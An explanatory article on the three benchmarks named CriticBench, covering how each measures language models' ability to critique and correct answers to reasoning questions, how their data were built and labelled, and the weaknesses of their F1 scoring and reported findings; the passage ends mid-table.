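# CriticBench: testing how well language models critique and correct reasoning

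## Critique, correction and the three benchmarks named CriticBench

CriticBench is a benchmark that measures how well language models judge and correct answers to reasoning questions. Lin, Gou and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong introduced it in February 2024. It contains 3,825 answers that several language models wrote to questions in mathematics, common sense, programming and related subjects. The model under test reads a question and an answer, decides whether the answer is right, and then tries to write a better one.

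The opening example in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the parts of the task. Razors come four to a pack at 4 dollars a pack, with a buy-one-get-one-free offer, and Heather has a 2-dollar coupon. If she buys two packs, what does each razor cost in cents? PaLM-2-L, the largest of a family of language models that Google released in 2023, answered 75. It calculated that two packs at 4 dollars each, less the coupon, cost 6 dollars for eight razors. When asked to review this answer, the same model wrote that the second pack was free, so Heather paid 2 dollars for eight razors, or 25 cents each, and it ended its review with the word "incorrect".

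The review is a critique, a written assessment that looks for flaws, and its closing judgement is the verdict. A correction would be a revised answer of 25, written with both the original answer and the critique in view. The model that writes the critique is the critic. Here the critic was judging its own answer, which is called self-critique. Judging another model's answer is cross-critique, and answering the question directly, without seeing another attempt, is generation.

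Researchers wanted to measure these skills for practical reasons. A dependable critic could grade more answers than any human staff could, and its grades could be used to train other models. *MM-CRITIC* (2025), a critique benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, adds feedback on students' essays as another use. A model that found its own mistakes could also improve itself with little human help. Critiques might also help people supervise AI systems whose work is too long or too difficult to check unaided, a problem called scalable oversight. In a different paper also titled *CriticBench*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give oversight and self-improvement as their two motives.

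These aims conflict a little. Luo and colleagues point out that a model able to improve itself also leaves less for human overseers to do. They also doubt that self-critique comes easily, because a model that could detect the flaw in its answer would not have written that answer. Checking a finished sum can be easier than producing it, so their argument is not decisive, but it is a good reason to measure the ability before relying on it. Related testing has continued with *RPCBench* (2026), which measures whether models detect faulty premises in requests for recommendations, a different task from marking answers. GPT-5.5 detected 59.6% of the faulty premises.

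These scores depend on the prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the item, while a few-shot prompt also includes several worked examples. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out its steps before giving an answer or, if it is acting as a critic, a verdict. Luo and colleagues combined few-shot prompting with chain-of-thought reasoning, using five examples each for mathematics and factual questions and three for code. Most of their models had been trained only to predict the next word of a text. Such models follow a pattern more readily than an instruction, so zero-shot prompts might have understated their ability.

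### Three benchmarks, one name

Luo and colleagues, at Google Research and UC San Diego, used the name CriticBench first, in October 2023. Lan and colleagues, at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Shanghai AI Laboratory, used it in a paper dated 21 February 2024, and Lin and colleagues' paper appeared within about a day of that. Lan's group later renamed its benchmark *CriticEval* for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2024. Lin's group kept the name CriticBench when its paper came out in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) 2024 that August. Calling the 2023 benchmark "Luo's benchmark" and using "CriticBench" only for Lin's avoids most of the confusion.

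*RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark that grades a critique by the correction it leads to, compares the three benchmarks. The size of CriticEval and the last column of the table below come from that comparison.

| Benchmark | Authors and date | Tasks | Size | What earns the score | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo's benchmark | Luo and colleagues, October 2023 | Maths word problems, code, factual multiple choice | 3,234 answers | Verdicts | No |
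| CriticEval, at first "CriticBench" | Lan and colleagues, February 2024 | Nine, including translation, summaries, chat, harmlessness, maths and code | 3,608 test items | Ratings and preferences, the text of critiques, corrections | Yes |
| CriticBench | Lin and colleagues, February 2024 | 15 datasets in five domains of reasoning | 3,825 answers | Verdicts and corrections | Yes |

Besides having a different range of tasks from the other two benchmarks, CriticEval covers comparison of two answers and "meta-feedback", which is criticism of a critique. It also grades the wording of critiques as well as the judgements they reach. To grade the wording, Lan and colleagues have GPT-4 compare each critique with a reference critique, which GPT-4 drafted and human annotators checked. GPT-4 then gives a mark from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. This captures something that a verdict alone misses,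 but it depends on trusting GPT-4's marking. Neither of the other two benchmarks has an equivalent score.

The name "CriticBench" alone doesn't identify which benchmark a citation refers to, but the author names or subtitle do. Lin's paper is subtitled "Benchmarking LLMs for Critique-Correct Reasoning", and the first version of Lan's is subtitled "Evaluating Large Language Models as Critic". Both groups also named their code repositories CriticBench. The introduction to *RealCritic* credits CriticBench to Luo and colleagues and, mistakenly, to a 2024 paper by Zheng and colleagues, which is about a training method called Critic-CoT. The comparison table in *RealCritic* correctly credits Lin's group. Some researchers combine the two 2024 benchmarks. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), for example, pools their data into one test.

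### The making of Luo's benchmark

Luo and colleagues took their questions from three existing datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school maths word problems, HumanEval has 164 short Python programming tasks, and TruthfulQA has 817 questions that people often get wrong because of a common misconception. PaLM-2 models of five sizes, plus a variant with extra training on code, answered each maths and factual question 64 times and each programming task 100 times. The researchers used only PaLM-2 models because the usage terms of OpenAI's and Meta's models would have complicated an open release.

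This produced about 780,000 answers, which a program marked by comparing numbers for GSM8K, running unit tests (small automatic checks of the code's output) for HumanEval, and matching the chosen option against the key for TruthfulQA. Most of the answers would have made poor test items. Some were obviously wrong, and many belonged to questions that were far too easy or far too hard for the models.

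To avoid obvious errors, the researchers chose convincing wrong answers. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times, giving the correct answer x 50 times, y 40 times and z 10 times. The researchers would then take the wrong answer from the 40 responses that gave y, because y is the model's most common mistake. Two programs are seldom identical, so for code they chose from the failing programs that passed the most unit tests. A program that passes eight tests out of ten probably fails only on a corner case. For maths and factual questions they also favoured longer answers, reasoning that a long correct answer is less likely to be a lucky guess and that the error in a long wrong one is harder to spot.

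For the difficulty of the questions they defined a correctness rate:

$$\text{correctness rate} = \frac{\text{number of samples with the correct answer}}{\text{number of samples with the most common wrong answer}}$$

In the case above, the rate is 50/40, or 1.25. A rate near 1 means that the model gives the correct answer about as often as one particular wrong answer. A very high rate indicates an easy question, while a rate near 0 indicates one that is too hard or has a wrong answer key. The benchmark kept GSM8K questions with rates between about 0.35 and 1.41, so it would keep this question and the razor problem, which has a rate of 0.93. For TruthfulQA, the upper limit was about 2.83. For HumanEval, the researchers used the ratio of correct to incorrect programs and dropped only questions with a ratio above 1, which makes the coding part harder than the rest by design. In the paper's appendix,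 a sample TruthfulQA question has a rate of 16 and a HumanEval one has a ratio of 1.08, both above these limits. Perhaps they come from the pool before filtering.

The remaining set had 1,136 answers to GSM8K questions, 1,082 to HumanEval and 1,016 to TruthfulQA, with exactly half of the answers in each part correct. This balance allows plain accuracy to serve as the score, since a critic that guesses at random or gives every answer the same verdict gets 50%. Luo and colleagues ran each critic eight times and averaged its accuracy. They scored only the verdict, arguing that a model that reasons well usually reaches the right one.

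### What Luo and colleagues found

Small and medium models from the PaLM-2 family and Meta's LLaMA and LLaMA-2 families performed about as well as chance as critics. Among models without further tuning, only PaLM-2-L did clearly better than chance on the maths and factual questions. ChatGPT was included only for reference, since OpenAI had not disclosed its size and had trained it to follow instructions. Luo and colleagues took these results as support for the idea that critique is an emergent ability, absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. The results fit that idea, but one model clearly above chance is not enough to tell whether the ability appears suddenly or develops gradually between medium and large sizes.

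All the models did poorly at judging code. PaLM-2-L reached 54.14%, or about 45 more correct verdicts than guessing would give over 1,082 programs. The paper notes that even expert engineers find it difficult to judge a program without running it, and predicts that a tool for running code would help considerably. That is plausible, but the test itself may be part of the problem. The instructions told the critic to reject programs that were correct but prohibitively slow, and one of the worked examples does so, but the labels came from unit tests. A slow program that passed its tests would therefore be labelled correct, and a critic that followed the instructions would be marked wrong.

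Wrong answers can also be labeled correct. One program in the appendix is meant to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It wrongly counts pairs whose distance equals the threshold, yet it is labeled "correct". It is unclear how common such cases are.

Larger PaLM-2 models were better at judging their own answers on GSM8K, but every size stayed near 50% on TruthfulQA. Luo and colleagues suggest that errors on GSM8K's word problems are mostly slips in reasoning or arithmetic, which a model can catch on a second look, while errors on TruthfulQA come from false beliefs that the model still holds when it checks. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but it fits another of their results. PaLM-2-L beat chance on TruthfulQA when the answers came from a mixture of models, so it could apparently recognize some misconceptions that it did not share.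 The selection of items also makes the test harder for self-critique, because the wrong answers a model has to judge contain the errors it makes most often.

Critics were also least accurate on the questions where models were least certain of the answer. The researchers measured certainty without using the correct answer, by taking the logarithm of the ratio between how often a model gave its most common answer and how often it gave its second most common. Across PaLM-2 models, on data not filtered for difficulty, critique accuracy rose with certainty. Questions that are hard to answer are therefore usually hard to critique as well, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a critic when the model is uncertain.

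### Self-check before a majority vote

Luo and colleagues tried that use anyway. They started with the existing technique of self-consistency, which samples many answers to a question and takes the most common one. They added a filter called self-check, in which the model reviews the answers before the vote and discards those it judges wrong. To save computation, they applied the filter only when the certainty score was below 1 for ChatGPT and PaLM-2, or below 2 for GPT-4. If the logarithm has base 2, as their examples imply, the leading answer in these cases had fewer than twice the runner-up's votes for ChatGPT and PaLM-2, and fewer than four times for GPT-4. The figures are percentages of GSM8K questions answered correctly.

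| Model | One answer | Vote among 64 | Vote after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 76.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 |
| PaLM-2 | 80.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 95.8 | 96.2 |

The reported gain is an average cut of 9.55% in the remaining errors. This is a modest number of questions. On the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, self-check added about 7 correct answers for ChatGPT, 18 for PaLM-2 and 5 for GPT-4, after the vote had already produced most of the improvement. The gain for PaLM-2 looks solid enough, but chance could account for the other two. GSM8K was also the favourable case, as the only part of the benchmark where self-critique improved with model size, and nothing here suggests that self-check would help with TruthfulQA.

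### What Lin and colleagues added

Luo's benchmark doesn't test correction. It can show that PaLM-2-L recognised 75 cents as wrong, but not whether the model would produce 25 when asked for a new answer. Lin and colleagues added that step, so their benchmark tests generation, critique and correction on the same items. They also expanded the coverage from three datasets to 15, adding common sense, symbolic puzzles and algorithmic tasks such as counting objects.

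The answers in Lin and colleagues' CriticBench come from the GPT, LLaMA and Vicuna families rather than from PaLM-2 alone, so its results are less likely to reflect the quirks of one developer's models. Its data is also available to other researchers. Luo and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they were working through a compliance review before releasing their benchmark, but Tang and colleagues still listed it as unreleased in January 2025. However, Lin and colleagues' benchmark lacks the simple 50% baseline for random guessing, because slightly more than half of its answers are wrong and it scores critics on how well they flag those answers.

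## How the 2024 CriticBench was built and how it scores models

Lin and colleagues took their questions from 15 published datasets in five domains. They used some datasets whole, drew 300 questions at random from others, and reused earlier researchers' selections from GSM8K and MATH. The whole datasets contribute exactly as many answers as they have questions, so each question apparently appears once, with one model's answer.

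| Domain | Datasets and number of answers | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | GSM8K 250, MATH 500, AQuA 254, TabMWP 300 | 1,304 |
| Common sense | CSQA 300, AmbigNQ 300, StrategyQA 229, HotpotQA 300 | 1,129 |
| Symbolic | Penguins 146, Colored Object 250, Date 250 | 646 |
| Code | MBPP 300, HumanEval 164 | 464 |
| Algorithmic | Object Counting 250, Repeat Copy 32 | 282 |

Mathematics and common-sense questions account for almost two-thirds of the answers, so they dominate any overall score. The common-sense questions also test a good deal of factual recall, such as which Florida county a road runs through. The algorithmic tasks require care more than insight. In one Repeat Copy item, the model must write "all cars eat gas" four times, omitting the words that start with a vowel from the first and third repetitions.

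Eight models wrote the answers: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of LLaMA-2 and three sizes of Vicuna, a family of chat models built on LLaMA. They all used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at each step. The researchers then removed answers with no valid reasoning. For example, when asked how many of 1,000 students left a hall by exit C, one model wrote "1000 - 30% - 3/5" over and over.

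The researchers then sampled at random from the remaining answers, keeping the number per model consistent. Luo's group had searched for convincing mistakes, whereas the errors in CriticBench are simply the ones these eight models made. The share of wrong answers therefore differs a lot between domains, which matters for the scoring.

### Labelling the answers

A program gave each answer a first label by comparing it with the answer key or, for code, by running tests. GPT-4 then judged the answer, including its reasoning, and a person decided the label when the two disagreed.

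One HumanEval task shows why a second check was useful. The program has to take a sentence and return only the words whose length is a prime number. The model's solution keeps only words of 2, 3, 5 or 7 letters, so it wrongly drops an 11-letter word such as "information", which could appear because sentences can be up to 100 characters long. The longest word in the tests has nine letters, so the program passes them all. GPT-4 labeled it wrong, the human reviewer agreed, and the final label is "wrong".

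An AQuA question asks how long two machines take to make 10 yo-yos between them if one makes a yo-yo every 6 minutes and the other every 9. The correct answer is option C, 36 minutes. A model calculated 120 minutes and wrote "C) 120". The program that checked answers accepted this because the letter matched, but GPT-4 and the reviewer rejected it. On HotpotQA, the program made the opposite mistake, rejecting the correct answer "Polk County" because the key had only "polk".

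The reviewers sided with GPT-4 in all three examples the paper prints. Lin and colleagues do not report how often the program and GPT-4 disagreed, or which was usually right. During the review, they found that some questions in the Date dataset had no correct option. In one, a couple who married on 2 January 1958 have their fifth anniversary in 1963, but none of the six options is in that year.

A weakness of this procedure is that GPT-4 was also one of the critics the benchmark tested. If the human reviewers were always right, any remaining wrong labels are ones where GPT-4 and the program made the same mistake. When GPT-4 repeats that mistake as a critic, its judgment is scored as correct, while a critic that catches the mistake is scored as wrong.

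Medical researchers call the practice of checking only the disagreements "discrepant resolution". The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises against it in its statistical guidance on diagnostic tests, because two methods that agree may both be wrong. The FDA also warns that a new test will look too good when the standard it is compared against includes the test's own results. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that researchers usually advise against the practice because it gives biased estimates.

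The bias in CriticBench may well be small. An answer key is a much better check than most imperfect medical tests, at least for arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. It is weakest where bad reasoning leads to a correct final answer, or where the tests for a piece of code cover too little. Having people check a few hundred answers on which GPT-4 and the checking program agreed would have given an estimate of the bias. Lin and colleagues describe no such check, though they acknowledge that errors may remain.

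### Three stages and their prompts

Each model first generates answers using chain-of-thought reasoning, then critiques and corrects answers. All models critique the same fixed set of answers, and each bases its corrections on its own critiques. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to 0 throughout.

One worked example in the prompts illustrates the last two stages, critique and correction. Herman feeds his birds half a cup of food every morning and every afternoon in December, January and February. The original answer multiplies one cup a day by three months and gets 3 cups. The critique identifies the mistake of treating three months as three days and ends with "wrong". The correction adds the 31, 31 and 28 days in those months and gets 90 cups.

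Lin and colleagues tried three kinds of critique prompt: zero-shot for a verdict alone, zero-shot with chain of thought, and few-shot with chain of thought. The few-shot prompt has four worked examples for GSM8K. Models without instruction training got only the few-shot prompt. Auto-J and UltraCM, two models that other researchers had trained to write critiques, used their own output formats, and Lin and colleagues extracted the verdicts with a set of rules. They tested correction with a zero-shot chain-of-thought prompt and a few-shot prompt.

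Both zero-shot critique prompts tell the model to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." The wording comes from self-correction experiments by Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, where the model had just written the answer itself. In CriticBench, another model had usually written it. Phi-2 and the Mistral models never reviewed their own answers, because they contributed none to the benchmark. The wording also suggests that the answer has problems.

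The wording of a review prompt can affect scores. When Huang and colleagues tried three review prompts on LLaMA-2, its accuracy on GSM8K after one round of self-correction ranged from 43.5% to 58.0%. CriticBench's few-shot prompts refer neutrally to "the above answer", so a difference between a model's zero-shot and few-shot scores could come from the examples, the wording or both.

The examples also have flaws. One shows a function that should compare every pair of words in a list. The printed code lacks the second of its two required loops and would crash, yet the example's critique praises its "two nested loops" and calls it correct. If the models saw the example in this form, it taught them to approve a broken program.

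### Correction with an oracle

In the oracle setting, the model revises only the answers labeled wrong. About 48.37% of the original answers are correct and stay unchanged, so no model can score below that. A model that corrected one in ten of the wrong answers would score 53.5%.

Huang and colleagues had already objected to this kind of test because someone who knows which answers are wrong has little need of a model to solve the problem, and because in practice much of the difficulty lies in leaving correct answers alone. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) supports their objection. Researchers told five models whether their first answer was right, without revealing the solution, and accuracy rose by 1.1 to 7.4 percentage points compared with unaided self-reflection. Much of the gain, especially among the weaker models, came from keeping correct answers, which the models did 97% to 99.9%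 of the time.

CriticBench raises that figure to 100% by design. Lin and colleagues also don't mention any extra message telling the model that the answer is wrong. If the prompts were otherwise identical, the gap between a model's ordinary and oracle scores is the share of answers it changed from right to wrong.

### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

The score for generation and correction is accuracy, the number of correct answers *c* divided by the number of questions *N*:

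$$S_a = \frac{c}{N}$$

About 1,850 of the 3,825 original answers are correct, or 48.37%, and Lin and colleagues use this figure as the baseline for correction. A model whose corrections score lower has apparently made the answers worse. But Lin and colleagues do not explain whether the new answers went through the same three-step labelling as the original ones. If only a program marked the new answers, a model that repeated "Polk County" would lose a point for an answer that counted as correct in the baseline.

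The critique score is an F1 score for the task of flagging wrong answers. Suppose a critic flags *m* answers, *n* answers are really wrong, and *w* answers are both. Precision is the share of the flags that are justified, recall is the share of the errors that the critic catches, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{w}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{w}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2w}{m+n}$$

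CriticBench has about 1,975 wrong answers. If a critic flags 1,500 answers as wrong and 1,200 of them actually are, its precision is 80% and its recall is 60.8%. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 69.1%.

### What a critic can score without reading

To interpret 69.1 one has to know what a critic could get by guessing. Let *p* be the error rate, 0.5163 in CriticBench as a whole. A critic that flips a coin for each answer catches half of the errors, so its recall is 0.5. A share *p* of its flags is justified, so its precision is *p*. Its expected score is

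$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times p \times 0.5}{p + 0.5} = \frac{p}{p+0.5} = \frac{0.5163}{1.0163} \approx 50.8\%$$

This is the "random guessing" baseline in the paper. A critic can do much better than that, still without reading anything, by calling every answer wrong. Its recall is then 1 and its precision is still *p*:

$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p} = \frac{1.0326}{1.5163} \approx 68.1\%$$

Lin and colleagues do not report this second baseline, which is calculated here from their error rate. The critic that scored 69.1 gave the right verdict on 72% of the answers. A critic that calls every answer wrong would be right on only 52%, yet it would score just one point lower.

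F1 rewards flagging everything on other datasets too. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that a classifier with no information about individual items gets its best expected score by marking them all positive, whatever the base rate. F1 also gives cautious critics low scores, even when they are accurate. A critic that flagged only 5% of the answers in CriticBench, and was right every time, would score 17.7, far below the coin-flip baseline of 50.8. A score below that baseline therefore doesn't show that a critic's verdicts are worse than random.

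F1 also depends on the error rate. The last column below gives the score of a hypothetical critic that consistently catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of correct ones. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates, and the coin-flip figures match its baselines.

| Domain | Answers that are wrong (%) | Coin-flip F1 | Always-wrong F1 | F1 of the 80/20 critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
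| Mathematics | 66.5 | 57.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Common sense | 44.0 | 46.8 | 61.1 | 77.9 |
| Symbolic | 34.5 | 40.8 | 51.3 | 73.4 |
| Code | 62.9 | 55.7 | 77.2 | 83.4 |
| Algorithmic | 34.0 | 40.5 | 50.8 | 73.1 |
| All | 51.6 | 50.8 | 68.1 | 80.5 |

The imaginary critic scores 11 points higher on mathematics than on algorithmic tasks, although it is equally good at both. Raw F1 scores are therefore not directly comparable between sets with different error rates. This applies to two domains of CriticBench, the answers of two different models, or two separate benchmarks. Comparing several critics on the same set is safer, but how readily a critic says "wrong" still affects its score.

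F1 is poorly suited to class imbalance (unequal numbers of right and wrong answers), although Lin and colleagues chose it partly to deal with that problem. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) point out that F1 changes with the proportion of positives and gives no credit for true negatives, which in CriticBench are the correct answers that a critic accepts. They recommend balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of correct answers accepted. On this measure, the coin-flip and always-wrong critics both get 50%, and the 80/20 critic gets 80% in every domain.

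Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices between three judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 61.7% for F1. They defined the best judge as the one that most accurately ranked models by how often they misbehave, a task for which balanced accuracy has a theoretical advantage. Someone who mainly wants to catch errors might reasonably give missed errors more weight than false alarms. Publishing precision and recall beside each F1 score would have let readers choose their own weighting.

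### Why only the verdict counts

The rest of the critique doesn't count toward the score. A critic could reject the yo-yo answer of 120 minutes because its own answer is 72, and still get full credit.

In their limitations section, Lin and colleagues defend not marking the text of critiques. They argue that detailed marking criteria suit particular tasks, and that no fixed list can define a good critique because tasks differ and people's standards change. Marking the text would also require either human annotators, who are expensive, or GPT-4, which has errors and biases of its own. If GPT-4 were the marker, the benchmark could not evaluate it as a critic. They also think the most important part of a critique in reasoning tasks is judging whether the reasoning and its result contain an error.

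The point about generality is persuasive for a benchmark that covers both Python programs and questions about penguins. The objection to GPT-4 is also fair, but it applies in a weaker form to Lin and colleagues' own labels, which GPT-4 helped to produce. Whether the verdict matters most depends on the use. A verdict may be enough for filtering out bad answers, but a person who has to fix a program needs to know where the bug is. Lin and colleagues concede that measuring critique well remains difficult and call for finer measures that rely less on costly human annotation.

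## What the 2024 tests found, and which findings the tables support

Newer models have long since replaced the 17 that Lin and colleagues tested. Fifteen were general-purpose models: GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, six versions of LLaMA-2, three of Vicuna, three models from the French company Mistral, and Phi-2, a small Microsoft model. The other two, Auto-J and UltraCM, were trained specifically to critique and were tested only on critique. In the names below, "70b" means 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

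| Model | Generation | Critique, few-shot | Critique, zero-shot verdict only | Correction, few-shot | Correction, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.33 | 86.04 | 81.62 | 69.96 | 74.80 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.72 | 59.88 | 69.94 | 51.24 | 61.22 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 58.43 | 63.98 | – | 49.78 | 56.16 |
| LLaMA-2-70b | 55.53 | 52.48 | – | 46.93 | 55.35 |
| LLaMA-2-70b chat | 51.53 | 59.92 | 67.64 | 44.84 | 55.66 |
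| Mistral-7b | 47.37 | 55.70 | – | 42.61 | 53.23 |
| Auto-J (13b) | – | 65.29 (own format) | – | – | – |
| UltraCM (13b) | – | 61.11 (own format) | – | – | – |

On the critique task, guessing at random scores 50.8, and labeling every answer wrong scores 68.1. On the correction task, 48.37% of the original answers were already right, so a model must score above that to improve on them.

### Better answerers are usually better critics

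Lin and colleagues report a linear relationship between generation and critique, and their table supports a fairly strong one. Across the 15 general-purpose models, the correlation between generation and few-shot critique scores is 0.80. Without GPT-4, which is far ahead on both, it falls to 0.67. Leaving out Phi-2 raises the correlation to 0.88, because Phi-2 answered 45.2% of the questions correctly, more than any LLaMA-2 or Vicuna model below 70b, but scored only 25.8 as a critic. Lin and colleagues suggest that Phi-2's training on textbook-style material and exercises taught it to solve problems but not to judge solutions. Nine of the 15 models are versions of LLaMA-2 or Vicuna, so there are fewer than 15 independent data points.

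The critique scores themselves are less impressive than the trend. Only GPT-4 beat the always-wrong baseline with every prompt. GPT-3.5 beat it only with the zero-shot, verdict-only prompt, and no other model beat it with any prompt.

It is possible to work out roughly how often a critic was right from its F1 score. If *w* is the number of errors it caught and *e* the number of verdicts it got wrong, then

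$$F_1 = \frac{2w}{2w+e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = 2w\left(\frac{1}{F_1}-1\right)$$

GPT-4's few-shot score of 86.0 means that it caught at least about 1,490 of the 1,975 wrong answers and that between 83% and 87% of its verdicts were right. This clearly shows skill, even allowing for GPT-4's part in labelling the answers. By the same calculation, GPT-3.5's score of 59.9 means that between 43% and 70% of its verdicts were right. For GPT-3.5 and most of the other models, the score alone does not show whether they judged better than chance.

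### Correction is harder

With the ordinary few-shot prompt, only GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the two Mixtral models improved the overall accuracy of the answers they were given to correct. Mixtral-8x7b raised it by 1.4 percentage points, or 54 answers out of 3,825. GPT-4 raised it by 21.6 points, but it was less accurate after seeing another model's attempt and its own critique of that attempt (70.0%) than when it answered from scratch (74.3%). Weak models were more accurate when correcting than when answering unaided. LLaMA-2-7b, for example, scored 42.3% on correction and 31.7% unaided, presumably because it kept many right answers that it could not have produced.

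Lin and colleagues write that the linear correlation between generation and correction is "not prominent". In their table it is 0.87, higher than the correlation between generation and critique, and it hardly changes when GPT-4 is excluded. However, among the other 14 models, ten extra points in generation go with only about three in correction, compared with about seven in critique. A model that leaves every answer unchanged scores 48.37 in correction whatever its ability, so it makes sense that correction scores are close together.

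Critique scores predict correction less well, with a correlation of 0.75, or 0.42 without GPT-4. In the first version of the paper, Lin and colleagues concluded that a model able to tell right answers from wrong ones "is not able to rectify them". They later wrote that it may not always be able to. The softer wording is better because GPT-4's results count against the original claim, and a middling F1 score is weak evidence of whether a model could tell the answers apart.

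The 48.37 baseline may also be slightly too high. In the generation test, the eight models that wrote the original answers averaged about 49% on common-sense questions, yet 56% of the common-sense answers in the benchmark count as correct. In the other four domains, the two figures differ by at most about four points. The most likely explanation is that only a program marked the new answers, and it rejected near-misses such as "Polk County". Using the eight models' generation scores instead would lower the overall baseline to about 47%, but the same four models would still be the only ones above it.

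### What the oracle adds

Every score rose in the oracle setting, where the models could not change right answers to wrong ones. Lin and colleagues take the rise as evidence that reliable outside feedback makes correction much more effective. But if the prompts were otherwise the same, the whole rise comes from preventing those changes. GPT-4 gained 26.4 points by correcting wrong answers in both settings, but in the ordinary setting it also lost 4.8 points by changing right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 gained 12.9 points from its corrections and lost 10.0 in the ordinary setting.

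By this measure, the repair rates are low. GPT-4 fixed 51% of the wrong answers, GPT-3.5 25%, and no other model more than 16%. LLaMA-2-13b fixed 5%. A model that knows which answers are wrong can leave the right ones alone, but it still has to find the correct solutions to the rest.

More detailed feedback might help models correct their answers. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, found that models could fix mistakes when told where the mistakes were. Correction also depends on the difficulty of the problem. In a later test with only wrong answers, Tang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3.1-70B corrected 85% of them on GSM8K but 19% on olympiad problems.

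Lin and colleagues also say that the stronger models, from LLaMA-2-70b to GPT-4, did worse with the oracle than when answering directly. That is true of GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2-70b and both Mixtral models, but LLaMA-2-70b chat did better with the oracle, 55.7% against 51.5%, and so did GPT-4, by half a point. Their explanation, that wrong answers mislead the models, has more support than the two exceptions suggest. A model that kept its right answers and answered the remaining questions afresh could not score below its own generation score. The other four models did score below theirs, so they would have done better on those remaining questions without being shown the wrong answers. However, the generation and correction prompts differ, which could account for the smallest gap, 0.2 points for LLaMA-2-70b.

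### Logic and detail

Lin and colleagues class code tasks as depending on logic, algorithmic and symbolic tasks as depending on attention to detail, and mathematics as depending on both. They report that models critique and correct better on tasks where logic matters most. The averages below cover the 15 general-purpose models.

| Domain | Generation | Critique | Coin-flip baseline | Correction | Original answers correct |
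|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35.09 | 48.29 | 57.08 | 37.12 | 33.51 |
| Common sense | 49.13 | 54.13 | 46.82 | 43.51 | 55.98 |
| Symbolic | 70.12 | 49.68 | 40.84 | 68.67 | 65.48 |
| Code | 37.95 | 49.24 | 55.73 | 39.48 | 37.07 |
| Algorithmic | 65.30 | 26.81 | 40.51 | 62.08 | 65.96 |

The claim about critique is based on comparing critique scores with generation scores. Critique scores are higher in mathematics and code, and lower in symbolic and algorithmic tasks. But the critique score is an F1 score, which depends on how many of the answers are wrong, while the generation score is plain accuracy. Marking every answer wrong would earn a critique score of 77.2 on code, far above the average generation score of 38.0, and 50.8 on algorithmic tasks, below the generation score of 65.3. The reported pattern would therefore appear even if the models marked every answer wrong without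 reading it.

The ranking of task types changes when scores are compared with the coin-flip baseline. Critics scored 8.8 points above the baseline on symbolic tasks, which were supposed to be a weak spot, and 6.5 points below it on code. GPT-4 was also furthest above the baseline on symbolic tasks, by 50 points, compared with 36 on code. A divide between logic-focused and detail-focused tasks does not explain these results.

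The algorithmic tasks do stand out, with scores averaging 13.7 points below the baseline. The low scores seem to come from critics rarely flagging answers as wrong, rather than from confusing right answers with wrong ones. Of the 282 algorithmic answers, 96 are wrong, and with so few answers it is sometimes possible to reconstruct the counts behind a score. Vicuna-7b's 2.04 fits a critic that flagged two answers and was right about one. LLaMA-2-70b's 16.98 fits ten flags, nine of them right. (The only other combinations that produce these scores would make both critics far worse than chance.) By these counts, LLaMA-2-70b was usually right when it flagged an answer, but it missed 87 of the 96 errors.

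The evidence on correction is better. GPT-3.5 answered 90.4% of the algorithmic questions correctly on its own, but when it revised other models' answers, the share that were correct fell from 66.0% to 58.2%. On code, its revisions raised the share of correct programs from 37.1% to 61.9%, close to the 68.3% it scored unaided. GPT-4 shows the same contrast. Its corrected programs were slightly better than the ones it wrote from scratch, 76.3% against 74.6%, but its corrected algorithmic answers scored 17 points lower than its unaided ones. Lin and colleagues say that any model improves the programs it corrects if its own generation score on code is higher than their initial score. Phi-2 is an exception. It wrote correct programs half the time, but its revisions lowered the share of correct programs from 37.1% to 35.3%.

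So code was easier to correct than the algorithmic tasks, at least for the stronger models. It is less clear that logic is the reason. After GPT-4's corrections, 92.4% of symbolic answers were right, close to the 93.3% it scored unaided, although these tasks are meant to depend on detail. Most of the algorithmic answers come from a single dataset about counting objects, and the sample "logic" task in the paper's appendix asks for a function that multiplies length, width and height. Common-sense questions, where only GPT-4 improved on the original answers, don't clearly fit under either logic or detail. In the abstract of the version published by the ACL, Lin and colleagues claim a difference between tasks only for correction, and the tables support that claim.

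### Human feedback, examples and trained critics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards answers that people rate highly. According to Lin and colleagues, it lowered LLaMA-2's generation scores but consistently improved critique and correction. The table shows few-shot scores for each base model, then for its RLHF-trained chat version.

| Size | Generation | Critique | Correction | Correction, oracle |
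|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7b | 31.66 → 34.22 | 41.33 → 42.31 | 42.27 → 38.51 | 51.01 → 51.87 |
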